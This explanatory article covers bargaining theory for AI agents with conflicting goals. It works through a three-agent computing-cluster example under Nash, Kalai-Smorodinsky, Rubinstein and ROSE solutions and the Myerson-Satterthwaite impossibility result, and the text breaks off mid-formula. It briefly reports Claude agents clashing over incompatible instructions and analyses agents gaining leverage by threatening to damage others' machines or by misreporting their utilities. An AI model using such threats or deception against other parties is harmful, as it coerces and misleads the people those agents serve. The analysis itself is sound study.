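# How AI agents with conflicting goals can reach agreements that none of them vetoes

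## What it means for agents with conflicting goals to agree

An agreement among agents with conflicting goals is a plan that all of them accept even though no available plan gives them all what they want. Economists have long studied such agreements, usually with employers and unions or buyers and sellers in mind. Computer scientists took up the subject in the 1980s, when they began to expect that programs from different designers would have to deal with one another. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), companies now use software agents to negotiate supplier contracts, but they have yet to settle how much authority to give them. In 2026, Anthropic researchers gave three of the company's Claude agents incompatible instructions and put them on the same software project, and the agents came into conflict, according to *When AI Agents Clash*, a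 press account of the study.

### Terms and an example

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, either for itself or for a *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even if each AI agent is aligned with its own principal, the agents can still conflict when their principals' interests diverge.

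Suppose three agents have to schedule one computing cluster. One acts for a research team, one for a finance team and one for a security team. They can adopt any one of four plans but can't change it. Each plan commits all three teams to sharing the running costs. If they adopt none, the cluster stays off and each team uses only the machines it already has.

| Outcome | Research | Finance | Security |
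|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 4 | −1 |
| Plan B | −1 | 8 | 6 |
| Plan C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Plan D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entries are *utilities*, numbers that rank outcomes, and lotteries over outcomes, by how well they serve an agent's objective. The lotteries give the size of the numbers a meaning. The research agent's 10 for Plan A and 3 for Plan D mean that it is indifferent between getting D for certain and taking a 30% chance of A with a 70% chance of no deal, since 0.3 × 10 = 3. These numbers can't be used to compare research's 10 with finance's 8. Nash (1950) noted in *The Bargaining Problem* that if a function *u* represents someone's preferences, then so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a*, so the finance column would still describe the same agent if every number in it were multiplied by a hundred. The zero is also a choice. Nash put it at the outcome in which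 the bargainers do not cooperate, and the last row of the table follows that convention.

A *feasible outcome* is one that the agents can bring about, here any of the four plans or no deal. The *no-deal outcome*, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point, is what each agent gets if they reach no agreement. In *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, Roth (1977) describes a two-person bargaining problem using only the set of payoffs that feasible agreements can yield and the point that gives the payoffs without any agreement.

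A *veto* is an agent's power to impose the no-deal outcome by refusing a proposal. Nash's model includes a strong form of veto because it assumes that neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The assumption would fail if the finance agent could respond to a refusal by damaging the security team's machines, because refusing would no longer guarantee security its payoff of zero.

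Agent *i*'s utility from agreement *x* is *u*ᵢ(*x*), and its no-deal utility is *d*ᵢ. The *acceptable set* contains every feasible agreement *x* for which *u*ᵢ(*x*) ≥ *d*ᵢ for every agent *i*. Plan A is outside the set because it leaves security at −1, and security can get 0 by refusing. Plan B is also outside because it leaves research at −1. Plans C and D are in the set.

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. Going from no deal to either C or D is a Pareto improvement. Going from D to C is not, because research loses one unit, even though finance gains three and security gains one. All three agents therefore prefer either plan to no deal, but they disagree about which plan is better. Choosing between them requires a further principle, and bargaining theory has several formulas for doing so.

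An agreement is in the acceptable set if no agent loses by accepting it, but some agents may still reject it. For example, the research agent might turn down C in the hope of getting D. If finance and security turn down D in the hope of getting C, all three end up with zero.

The set depends as much on the bottom row of the table as on the plans. Suppose the security team had no machines of its own, so that failing to reach a deal left it at −2. Plan A would then be acceptable, and security would have reason to accept a schedule that leaves it worse off than it is in the original example. Agents with equal vetoes can therefore have very unequal bargaining power. The political scientist Richard Steinberg observed something similar in the world trade system, where every member had the same formal right to object but the largest members had much more influence over the result.

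### Incompatible objectives and pure opposition

Objectives are *incompatible* when no available outcome fully satisfies all of them. The agents' objectives for the cluster are incompatible because research does best under Plan A, finance and security do best under Plan B, and the cluster can run only one plan. *Pure opposition* is a much stronger condition, in which one agent's gain is always another's loss, as in chess. Two purely opposed agents with vetoes have nothing to negotiate, because any agreement that raised one above its no-deal utility would push the other below its own, and that agent would refuse.

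Pure opposition is rare, at least in theory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest strategic situations, those with two players and two moves each. When these games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four possible results, there are 144 of them, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With three or more players, total opposition among all of them is mathematically impossible. If finance and security are both totally opposed to research, then they gain and lose together. Something close to this happens in the cluster example, where finance and security both rank B first and C second.

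Whether agents' goals conflict does not determine whether they can reach a deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, showed that agents with contradictory goals can still gain by cooperating up to a certain point. They also gave an example in which agents with compatible goals cannot reach a deal. Two agents each want a particular block placed on top of another block. Either could achieve its own goal alone at a cost of 2, and there is a final arrangement that would satisfy both. But reaching that arrangement costs at least 8 in total, so at least one agent would bear a higher cost than it would alone, and would refuse.

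### Three meanings of consensus

People use the word "consensus" for at least three different things, and research on AI agents contains all of them.

One kind of agreement is acceptance, in which a proposal passes because nobody blocks it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) describes a rule under which each member can support a proposal, stand aside or veto it. Standing aside lets the proposal through without endorsing it, so a proposal can pass with no active support. A member may stand aside because it mildly likes the proposal and sees no point in saying so, or because it dislike​s the proposal but judges that a veto would lose it more in future cooperation than it would gain now. The record of the meeting is the same in both cases. If the three agents adopt Plan C, one can infer that none of them thought a veto was worthwhile, but one can infer very little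 about what they wanted.

In computer science, consensus more often means that all agents settle on the same value or answer. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had groups of language-model agents try to agree on a number when none of them preferred any particular number. The groups did not reliably succeed, and larger groups did worse. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) concerns a similar problem, in which several agents work on one mathematical question and the system has to determine when their answers have stopped changing. The agents in these settings have nothing to lose from the result. Hammond and colleagues call such failures "miscoordination", meaning that agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and use "conflict" only for failures among agents whose goals differ.

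Agreement can also mean that all agents come to want the same thing. In the late 1980s the computer scientist Katia Sycara studied negotiation in which agents influence one another's goals by exchanging information. If the research agent persuaded the finance and security agents that research mattered most, all three might want Plan A.

Agreement among agents with conflicting goals is consensus as acceptance, which does not require shared preferences or shared beliefs. The three agents can adopt Plan C while wanting different schedules and holding different estimates of next month's demand, as long as each judges that C is better for it than no deal.

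### Other ways to settle the matter

A group can also decide without giving anyone a veto. Majority voting would select Plan B, which beats every other plan, and no deal, by two votes to one. Research is in the minority each time and ends up at −1. Majority voting allows this because the result depends only on how many agents prefer a plan, not on how the plan affects the rest.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) compared majority rule with unanimity. Three groups each had a representative, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 filled all three roles, with orders to do as well as possible for whichever group it was representing. In the 12 games with conflicting interests, each menu of eight plans contained exactly one compromise that was better for everyone than the fallback. Ali ran each game twice under each rule. Under majority rule, the representatives passed a plan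 in 15 of 24 runs, and each of those plans took points from one group. Under unanimity, they passed a plan in only two runs, and both plans benefited all three groups. In the other 22 runs, everyone got the fallback even though a better plan was on the menu. The study was small and used the same model for every representative, so the exact rates probably do not generalize well. The results match what James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described in human institutions, where unanimity protects each member from decisions against its will but makes decisions harder to reach.

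In arbitration, the agents let a third party choose and bind themselves to accept the choice. An arbitrator might well pick C or D, but could also pick B, and research could no longer refuse it. Agents can veto the arbitration itself, but if they all consent beforehand, they have accepted a procedure whose result they do not yet know.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, distinguish systems that one body designs from systems whose members have separate designers. A central designer who can show that some behaviour is good for the whole system can impose it on every agent without their consent. If the three teams' employer imposed the plan with the highest total utility, it would choose A or B, which both total 13, against 12 for C and 9 for D. A and B would each have been vetoed by at least one agent.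 Adding the utilities also assumes that the three columns are in the same units, which Nash's theory does not supply.

### What the agents know about each other

Real agents seldom know everything the table shows. *Private information* is anything one agent knows about its utility, options or observations that another does not. Nash excluded it by assuming that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of two cars approaching a junction. Each driver can tell from the other's lane where the other is going, but not how much getting there is worth to them. Similarly, finance and security may know that the research agent wants more hours on the cluster, but not whether Plan B really leaves it at −1 or it is reporting a loss to get a better plan.

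A fact that every agent knows may still not be *common knowledge*, which requires that all know it, all know that all know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor is running late. Every student has heard about the delay, but each may think that nobody else has. When one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late again, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but each student now knows that the others know.

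In the cluster example, suppose each agent has worked out separately that the research agent would veto Plan B. The security agent then has no reason to insist on B. But the finance agent doesn't know what the security agent has worked out, so it may still expect it to insist on B and may delay proposing C. The research agent could prevent this by openly stating that it would veto B, provided the others believed it. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, can model such cases exactly.

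### Origins of the field

Early work on groups of AI programs mostly assumed that the programs shared an interest. Jeffrey Rosenschein, who coined the term "benevolent agents" for such programs, dropped this assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents* (1985), written with Michael Genesereth. They showed that agents with different goals could resolve some conflicts by communicating and making deals, and that some mutually beneficial activities were impossible to coordinate without communication. On a retrospective page at Hebrew University, Rosenschein describes this as the first AI research to use game theory to analyse interactions among agents.

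Gilad Zlotkin and Rosenschein then asked what rules agents should negotiate under. They imagined representatives of several companies meeting to choose a protocol, which sets the kinds of deal their agents may make and the order of offers and counter-offers. An engineer would tell them which properties each protocol has in their domain, such as whether anyone could profit by building an agent that lies. Each company would then build an agent to serve its own interests. The agents should choose among the deals in what Zlotkin and Rosenschein called the *negotiation set*. A deal belongs to this set if it leaves no agent worse off than it would be without the deal, and if no other deal would be better for one agent without being worse for another. In the cluster example, C and D both belong to it. To keep the mathematics manageable, Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that agents keep their public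 commitments, that no negotiation affects a later one, and that no money changes hands. Most of their analysis also covers only two agents, and adding a third makes it possible for two to side against one.

Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation problems as situations in which agents, whether people, machines or organisations, could improve their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. They take the agents' basic preferences as given and distinguish "vertical" coordination, which is getting a machine to do what its principal intends, from "horizontal" coordination, which involves several principals whose preferences all count. Horizontal coordination raises questions of bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment that work on the vertical kind tends to neglect. They also argued that AI research had focused too much on pure conflict, such as chess and two-player poker. By their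 rough count, around 10 to 15% of the multi-agent references in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers.

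## How bargaining theory chooses among acceptable agreements

All three agents in the cluster example can accept either Plan C or Plan D, but the research agent prefers D and the other two prefer C. Nash listed conditions that a reasonable rule for making such choices should meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Other economists later replaced some of his conditions and arrived at different rules.

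### Nash's solution

Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, gives Nash's four conditions, or axioms, for two agents:

- Scale invariance: multiplying one agent's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change which agreement the rule picks.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both agents' positions, both get the same utility.
- Efficiency: the rule never picks an agreement if another feasible one would be better for both agents.
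- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the rule picks an agreement from a large set, it also picks that agreement from any smaller set that still contains it and has the same no-deal outcome.

The only rule that satisfies all four picks the agreement *x* with the largest product of gains over no deal:

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁) × (*u*₂(*x*) − *d*₂)

With more than two agents, the rule multiplies all their gains together. Vartiainen (2012) proves in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* that the same axioms lead to this rule.

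The proof assumes that agents can agree on lotteries as well as on sure outcomes. We can rescale each agent's utilities so that no deal gives each of them 0 and the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each of them 1. No feasible agreement can then give the two agents more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery that usually produced the (1, 1) agreement and occasionally produced the other would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum. All feasible agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line where the utilities sum to 2. Symmetry and efficiency leave (1, 1) as the only possible choice from this larger set. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule must also pick (1, 1) from the real set. By scale invariance, the rescaling does not affect which agreement the rule picks.

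In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter but have no money. Under Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gives up 8 units of utility and receives 20, while Jack gives up 4 and receives 9. Their gains are 12 and 5, and the product of those gains is 60. Bill's 12 can't be compared with Jack's 5, as with the columns in the cluster table.

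Nash described symmetry as assuming that the bargainers are equally skilled. Without it, the other three axioms allow a family of rules that raise each agent's gain to some exponent before multiplying the gains together. Vartiainen notes that one can read these exponents as bargaining power, since an agent with a higher exponent gets more.

In the cluster example, the product is 2 × 6 × 4 = 48 for C and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 for D. Nash's rule therefore picks C if the agents have to choose a sure plan.

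The answer changes if the agents can agree to a lottery. With about a 43% chance of A and a 57% chance of B, research has an expected utility of about 3.7, finance 6.3 and security 3.0. Their product is about 70, the highest that any lottery over the four plans can reach. All three agents would accept this draw, even though security would veto A on its own and research would veto B. Nash noted that a fair bargain might consist of an agreement to let chance decide who gains. The draw leaves either research or security at −1, so the agreement works only if the loser can't back out afterwards.

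Lotteries also make C a poor choice. A 28% chance of A and a 72% chance of B gives the agents 2.08, 6.88 and 4.04 on average, and all three prefer that to the 2, 6 and 4 they get from C. Agents that considered only sure plans would miss this improvement.

### Rules that replace one axiom

Nash's rule can make an agent worse off when a new option is added. Suppose two agents can reach payoffs of (10, 0), (7, 7) or (0, 10), or any lottery among them, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Nash's rule picks (7, 7), where the product of the two payoffs is 49. If (10, 6) also becomes available, the rule picks that instead, because its product is 60. The second agent's payoff drops from 7 to 6, even though all the original options are still available.

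Kalai and Smorodinsky's *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975) offered a rule that avoids this. They kept scale invariance, symmetry and efficiency, but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*. An agent's best is the highest utility it could get without pushing anyone below the no-deal outcome. Individual monotonicity requires that if the feasible set grows while one agent's best stays the same, the other agent does not lose. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives every agent the same fraction of its best, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example with (10, 6) added, both agents get about 7.14.

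Serrano compares Nash's rule with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution using a case in which two people split a dollar and the second gets almost no benefit from money beyond fifty cents. Nash's rule still splits the dollar evenly, because the second person's reduced benefit affects only splits that the rule would not have picked anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the second person only about a third of the dollar, because that person's best possible outcome is now worth about half as much to them. The disagreement is over whether an extreme outcome that nobody expects should influence the compromise. Vartiainen thinks that Nash's axiom is best suited to an arbitrator's decision, and reports the criticism that unused alternatives can matter strategically when agents bargain for themselves.

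The egalitarian solution gives all agents the same gain and makes that gain as large as possible. It satisfies a stronger monotonicity axiom, under which no agent loses when the feasible set grows, but it violates scale invariance. Among the sure plans it picks D, where everyone gains 3. Doubling every number in the research column would describe the same preferences, but the smallest gain would then be 4 under C and still 3 under D, so a rule that maximises the smallest gain would switch to C. For this reason, Vartiainen considers the egalitarian solution hard to justify as an account of how people behave. It makes more sense when the principals have a common measure, such as money, and agree to use it.

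If lotteries are allowed, all three rules mix Plans A and B:

| Rule | Chance of A | Research | Finance | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 43% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 47% | 4.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Egalitarian | 39% (7/18) | 3.28 | 6.44 | 3.28 |

Strictly equal gains or equal fractions would require finance to discard some utility. The table lets finance keep it because discarding it would not help the other two agents. The last row therefore shows the lottery that maximises the smallest gain. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky row, research and security each get half of their best (8.43 and 5.36), while finance gets about 80% of its best. The results are close in this example, but agents built to follow different rules could still reject one another's proposals.

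### Offers and counter-offers

The axioms specify an outcome but not the negotiation that leads to it, so Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, also derived a solution from a model of the negotiation. In the version that Serrano describes, two agents simultaneously demand shares of a pie. Each gets its demand if the two demands fit within the pie, and otherwise both get nothing. This game has many *Nash equilibria*, in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own demand. Any two demands that exactly use up the pie form an equilibrium, and so do two demands for the whole pie. Nash then made the agents slightly unsure how big the pie was, so that each had to weigh asking for a bit more against the risk of getting nothing. As the uncertainty shrinks, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

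*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two agents who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. An agent that rejects an offer makes the next one a round later. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of receiving one unit a round later. For simplicity, suppose both agents have the same δ and each agent's utility equals its share.

Call the proposer's share *s*. A responder that rejects can expect to get *s* as the next proposer, which is worth δ*s* now. The proposer therefore has to offer δ*s* and has no reason to offer more. Since the two shares make up the whole pie, *s* + δ*s* = 1, and

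*s* = 1/(1 + δ)

At δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53% and the other agent accepts 47% immediately. This is the game's only *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, meaning that neither agent's strategy includes a threat it would be unwilling to carry out. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50–50. When the agents' utilities are not simply their shares, the outcome still approaches Nash's solution.

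A program has no natural impatience, but Serrano points out that δ can also represent the probability that talks continue after a rejection. If the agents do discount at different rates, the more patient one gets more. In Vartiainen's calculation, an agent that discounts the future twice as fast as the other gets about a third of the pie when offers follow each other quickly. Rubinstein showed that if each agent instead loses a fixed amount per round of delay, the first proposer gets the whole pie when its loss per round is smaller than the other agent's.

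Other procedures lead to other solutions. Hervé Moulin designed one in which two agents bid for the right to propose. If the other agent rejects the winner's proposal, it gets to make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer with a probability equal to the winning bid. If it doesn't get that chance, there is no deal. Serrano shows why this produces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Vartiainen concludes that strategic reasoning can support any solution unless one restricts which procedures count as reasonable. In practice, whoever writes the negotiation protocol for a group of agents also largely chooses how they will share the gains.

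### Three or more agents

Rubinstein's model no longer gives a single answer when a third agent joins and every agent has a veto. The economist Avner Shaked showed that if δ is at least 1/2, three agents can end up with any division of the pie, including one that gives everything to one agent, even if every threat is credible.

Suppose the three agents expect research to get the whole pie, but finance uses its turn to propose a division that keeps something for itself. At least one of the other two agents would then get less than half. The agents' strategies call for that agent to reject the offer and receive the whole pie in the next round. Waiting is worth δ to it, which is at least half, so it rejects, and finance gains nothing by making the proposal. An agent that tried to depart from the new plan would meet the same response. An agent offered nothing can't gain by rejecting either, because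 the next proposal will also give it nothing.

Serrano attributes the problem to individual veto power, which lets agents build elaborate schemes of reward and punishment. Vartiainen proves the result with a similar scheme and shows how to exclude such schemes. If agents ignore the past, so that they always make the same proposal and judge offers by the same rule, there is again only one equilibrium. When the first agent to reject makes the next proposal, each responder must get δ times the proposer's share. With three agents, the proposer gets 1/(1 + 2δ), which approaches a third as δ approaches 1. But it isn't clear why an agent that can remember earlier rounds should ignore them, especially since punishing past behaviour can support useful cooperation.

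In *Multilateral Bargaining*, Krishna and Serrano (1996) changed the procedure instead. A proposer offers a complete division, and any agent that accepts its share can leave with it. The agents that rejected the offer continue bargaining with the proposer, which now represents those that left. The others can't punish an agent for accepting, because it already has its share. As agents leave, the game gets closer to the two-agent case, where Rubinstein's solution is unique, and induction extends that uniqueness to any number of agents. In *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, agents reach a single outcome in a similar way. They meet two at a time, and one agent leaves after each meeting. As the agents become more patient, the outcome approaches Nash's solution.

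Baliga and Serrano (2001), in *Multilateral Negotiations with Private Side-Deals*, found that several outcomes become possible again under the exit procedure if each responder learns only its own share. The procedure also requires a share that an agent can take before the others agree. The research agent can't take its part of Plan C and leave while finance and security are still deciding whether the cluster will run Plan C. Exit might work if the teams could guarantee research a fixed number of hours or a payment.

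Nash's solution and the alternating-offers game can give different results when two agents want the same thing. Vartiainen considers three agents whose payoffs must satisfy *u*₁ + max(*u*₂, *u*₃) ≤ 1, so raising agent 3's payoff to match agent 2's takes nothing from agent 1. When agents ignore history and δ approaches 1, the alternating-offers game gives each of them 1/2. Nash's solution gives agent 1 only 1/3 and the other two 2/3 each, because the product of the payoffs counts their shared interest twice. Under Nash's rule, a principal could therefore gain by sending two agents with the same objective instead of one.

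Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that although Nash's axioms extend to any number of agents, no strategic model of many-agent bargaining has become standard. In most of the models, nothing happens unless everyone agrees, but if finance and security could run a smaller cluster together, they could threaten to leave research out. Ray and Vohra (2024), in *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, extended Nash's approach to such cases. When payoff sets are convex, as they are with lotteries, their solution is the same as one in which each smaller group threatens to adopt its own Nash solution.

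### Threats and the no-deal outcome

Under Nash's rule, an agent gains if it can make the no-deal outcome worse for the others. Suppose research could disable security's own machines, so that security's utility without a deal would be −2 instead of 0. The lottery with the largest product of gains would then put about 53% on Plan A instead of 43%. Research's expected utility would rise from 3.7 to 4.8, and security's would fall from 3.0 to 2.3. Research could get this result without disabling anything, as long as the others believed it would disable the machines if there were no deal.

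In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (2022), the pseudonymous writer Diffractor looks at the same problem for agents that can pay each other, starting from a rule called the CoCo value. Under this rule, two agents each choose a fallback strategy, then cooperate to get the largest possible total and split the improvement over the fallback equally. An agent's best fallback strategy is the one that maximises its own payoff minus the other's. If one agent has an option that makes no difference to itself but that the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, it can demand $500 for not using it. The rule therefore gives agents a reason to develop ways of hurting each other.

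Diffractor first suggested restricting the fallback to an equilibrium, so that each agent's fallback strategy would be its best response if talks failed. This excludes threats that an agent makes only because it expects the other to give in. But a game can have many equilibria, some much better for one agent than for the other, and the agents would have to choose among them. One commenter proposed using as the fallback whatever happens when bargaining breaks down, but noted that agents who always agree never find out what that is.

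Later the same year, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". For two agents that can pay each other, it works as follows. Let *M* be the largest total payoff they can reach together. Suppose agent 1 commits to a strategy first. It can then pay agent 2 to respond in the way that produces the largest total, and the least agent 2 will accept is the most it could get for itself by responding selfishly. *S*₁ is the largest difference between these two amounts that agent 1 can create by its choice of strategy, and *S*₂ is the corresponding figure for agent 2. Averaging over who goes first gives agent 1

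*M*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2

and agent 2 the rest. Suppose the best total is 60 and agent 2 could get 40 by itself, so that agent 1 can extract 20. If agent 1 acquires a button that costs it nothing and destroys 100 units of agent 2's utility, pressing it lowers both figures by 100. The difference is still 20, so the button is worthless in negotiations.

The protection is incomplete because the harm no longer cancels out if agent 1 can arrange to harm agent 2 only when agent 2 makes a choice that agent 1 dislikes. The threat can then give agent 1 an advantage. Diffractor argues that this advantage is proportional to what agent 1 gains, whereas under the CoCo value it is proportional to the damage.

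A commenter objected that the ROSE value can be unfair to people who have already done useful work. In the commenter's example, Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since the bread is now worth nothing to him, the ROSE value has Alice pay one cent for it, and an honest baker can't make a profit. As a partial answer, the commenter suggested that Bob call Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1 and she is sure to want bread, she would commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she could promise to pay $2.02 if she does. Bob then recovers his costs, but Alice still gets nearly all the gain. This split depends on Bob being able to hand over the bread without agreeing on a price with Alice. If a sale requires both of them to accept a price, as it would with mutual vetoes, the ROSE value splits the gain equally. The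 objection therefore matters most when an agent has already done the work and has no way to hold out for a price.

With more than two agents, it is hard to define what a group can achieve, because that depends on whether the agents outside it cooperate, fight or form groups of their own. Diffractor first tried to extend the two-agent rule with the Shapley value, which gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join a group. This failed in an example where one of the agents was a bomb in a shared house. The bomb got 0 if it exploded and −1 if it didn't, so the other residents needed to give it 1 to stop it from exploding. The extended rule left it with only slightly more than −1, so it would have vetoed the agreement because it could get 0 by exploding.

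The final version gives each agent the additional amount that the group can extract once that agent joins, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. Diffractor proved that when agents can pay one another, this reaches the largest possible total and gives every agent at least what it could guarantee by itself. When they can't, a problem may have several ROSE solutions, and the agents would have to bargain over which to use. Diffractor left open whether such problems always have a solution, whether a simple set of axioms would single out the ROSE value, and whether there is an efficient way to calculate it for large groups.

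## Why a veto and private information can block good agreements

An agent with a veto can refuse any agreement that it expects to leave it below its no-deal utility, so its principal can send it into talks without first finding out what the other agents want. This protection depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are. If the agent accepts Plan C and then finds it worse than expected, it can no longer veto the plan.

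A veto also favours the status quo. Security would block Plan A even if it would lose very little and research would gain a great deal. If the agents could pay each other, research might buy security's consent, and the economist Ronald Coase argued that parties who can bargain without cost will find such payments. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, agree that this is not difficult when everyone's utilities are common knowledge. Agreeing on a payment is much harder when only security knows how much it would lose, because security can demand more than it needs. They cite American oil fields, where owners generally agreed that it was efficient to run each field as a single unit. In 1975, more than a century after the first US discovery, as many as 60% of fields in Oklahoma and 80% in Texas were still not fully unified.

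### Strategic refusal

Suppose the three agents can adopt only Plan C or Plan D, can't pay each other, and toss a coin if nobody objects to either plan. Research may call C unacceptable to get D, and finance may call D unacceptable to get C. The table gives research's expected utility first and finance's second.

| | Finance accepts both plans | Finance rejects D |
|---|---|---|
| Research accepts both plans | C or D: 2.5, 4.5 | C: 2, 6 |
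| Research rejects C | D: 3, 3 | No deal: 0, 0 |

Research and finance each gain by refusing if the other gives way. Research does better by refusing if it estimates less than a 20% chance that finance will also refuse, and finance does better by refusing if it estimates less than a one-in-three chance that research will. If both estimates are that low, both agents refuse and everyone gets zero, including security, which would have accepted either plan.

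If all utilities were common knowledge, finance could point out that research would rather have 2 than nothing. With private information, finance can't be sure of this. Suppose C is sometimes worth −1 to research, perhaps because it provides computing time only after a deadline, and only research knows when this is so. The agents would like to adopt C when research can accept it and D when it can't. But if the others always believe research, it will always say it can't accept C.

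The others could discourage lying by adopting D only some of the time after this claim and otherwise ending the talks. If they adopt D with probability π, research gets 3π by lying and 2 by accepting C, so it has no incentive to lie only if π is at most 2/3. When research is telling the truth, the agents therefore have to give up D at least a third of the time, even though all three prefer it to no deal. They could instead always adopt D, but that fails if finance sometimes has a genuine reason to refuse it.

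### When two traders can't always trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no negotiation procedure can avoid losses of this kind in a simple trading problem. A seller owns one object that a buyer wants. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not what it is worth to the other, and both care only about their expected gain. An efficient procedure would transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more. No procedure can do this if four conditions hold:

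- Voluntary participation: each trader, knowing its own value but not the other's, expects not to lose by taking part.
- Truthful reporting in equilibrium: neither trader expects to gain by misreporting its value if the other is honest.
- No outside subsidy: the seller receives only what the buyer pays.
- Overlapping ranges: the two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in its range, and the ranges overlap, so it is uncertain whether a trade would be worthwhile.

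The theorem covers more procedures than its condition about truthful reporting suggests. If both traders follow equilibrium strategies in a procedure, whatever offers, threats and delays it allows, a coordinator could instead ask each trader for its value in private and carry out its strategy for it. A trader that could gain by lying to the coordinator could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, which equilibrium rules out. The theorem therefore also applies to procedures with a confidential mediator.

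Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, explain the result by starting with a scheme that makes both traders report their values honestly. If the seller values the object at 0.3 and the buyer at 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3 and the seller receives 0.8. A trader's report affects whether they trade but not the price it pays or receives, so it has no reason to lie. But the buyer pays 0.5 less than the seller receives. Entry fees could cover only part of this shortfall, because a seller with a very high value or a buyer with a very low one expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to pay much. Every efficient procedure that keeps the traders honest gives them the same expected payoffs as some version of this scheme, so no other such procedure can remove the shortfall.

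Each condition matters, and relaxing it has a price:

| Condition relaxed | What becomes possible | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary participation | Efficient trade without a subsidy | Some traders must take part even though they expect to lose |
| Truthful reporting | Efficient trade at any price between the two values | Someone must be able to verify the values |
| No subsidy | Efficient trade with honest reports | An outsider must cover the shortfall |
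| Overlapping ranges | Efficient trade at a fixed price | Everyone must know in advance that the buyer values the object more |

The participation condition may be the easiest to relax, because whether agents accept a procedure depends on when they can veto it. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studied a procedure that lets a group make efficient decisions about a shared facility and cover its cost exactly. Agents would accept the procedure before learning their own preferences, but some would want to leave afterwards. Principals could therefore agree to such a procedure in advance and give up their vetoes over individual decisions, as in arbitration.

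If the seller's value is at most 4 and the buyer's is at least 5, they can always trade at 4.5 without reporting their values. Efficient trade is also possible when the ranges overlap, if the gaps between possible values are large enough. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing is efficient. It stops being efficient if values throughout the two ranges are possible, even with a small probability.

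Other changes to the setting also help. Garratt and Pycia showed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two traders can trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough. Ausubel and colleagues report that efficient trade may be possible when the traders' values are correlated, or when both already own part of the object. Two co-owners whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 can efficiently decide who should buy the other out, as long as neither owns more than about 79%. A co-owner who might end up either buying or selling has less reason to exaggerate their value in either direction. In the cluster example, it might therefore help to give each team some of the computing hours at the start and let them trade.

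Private information is a bigger obstacle to agreement when one agent's information affects what the deal is worth to the other. Suppose only the seller knows its value for an object, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the object is always worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. Both know that every trade would be worthwhile. But at a price of 0.6, the seller will sell only if its value is below 0.6. Its value in those cases averages 0.3, so the object is worth only 0.45 to the buyer on average. The buyer would lose on average at any positive price, and Ausubel and colleagues show that no voluntary procedure without a subsidy produces any trade. An agent selling data that only it has inspected could face this problem.

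### How much the traders lose

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a procedure in which the buyer and seller submit sealed prices. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Let the seller's value *s* and the buyer's value *b* each be equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. They trade only if

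*b* − *s* ≥ 1/4

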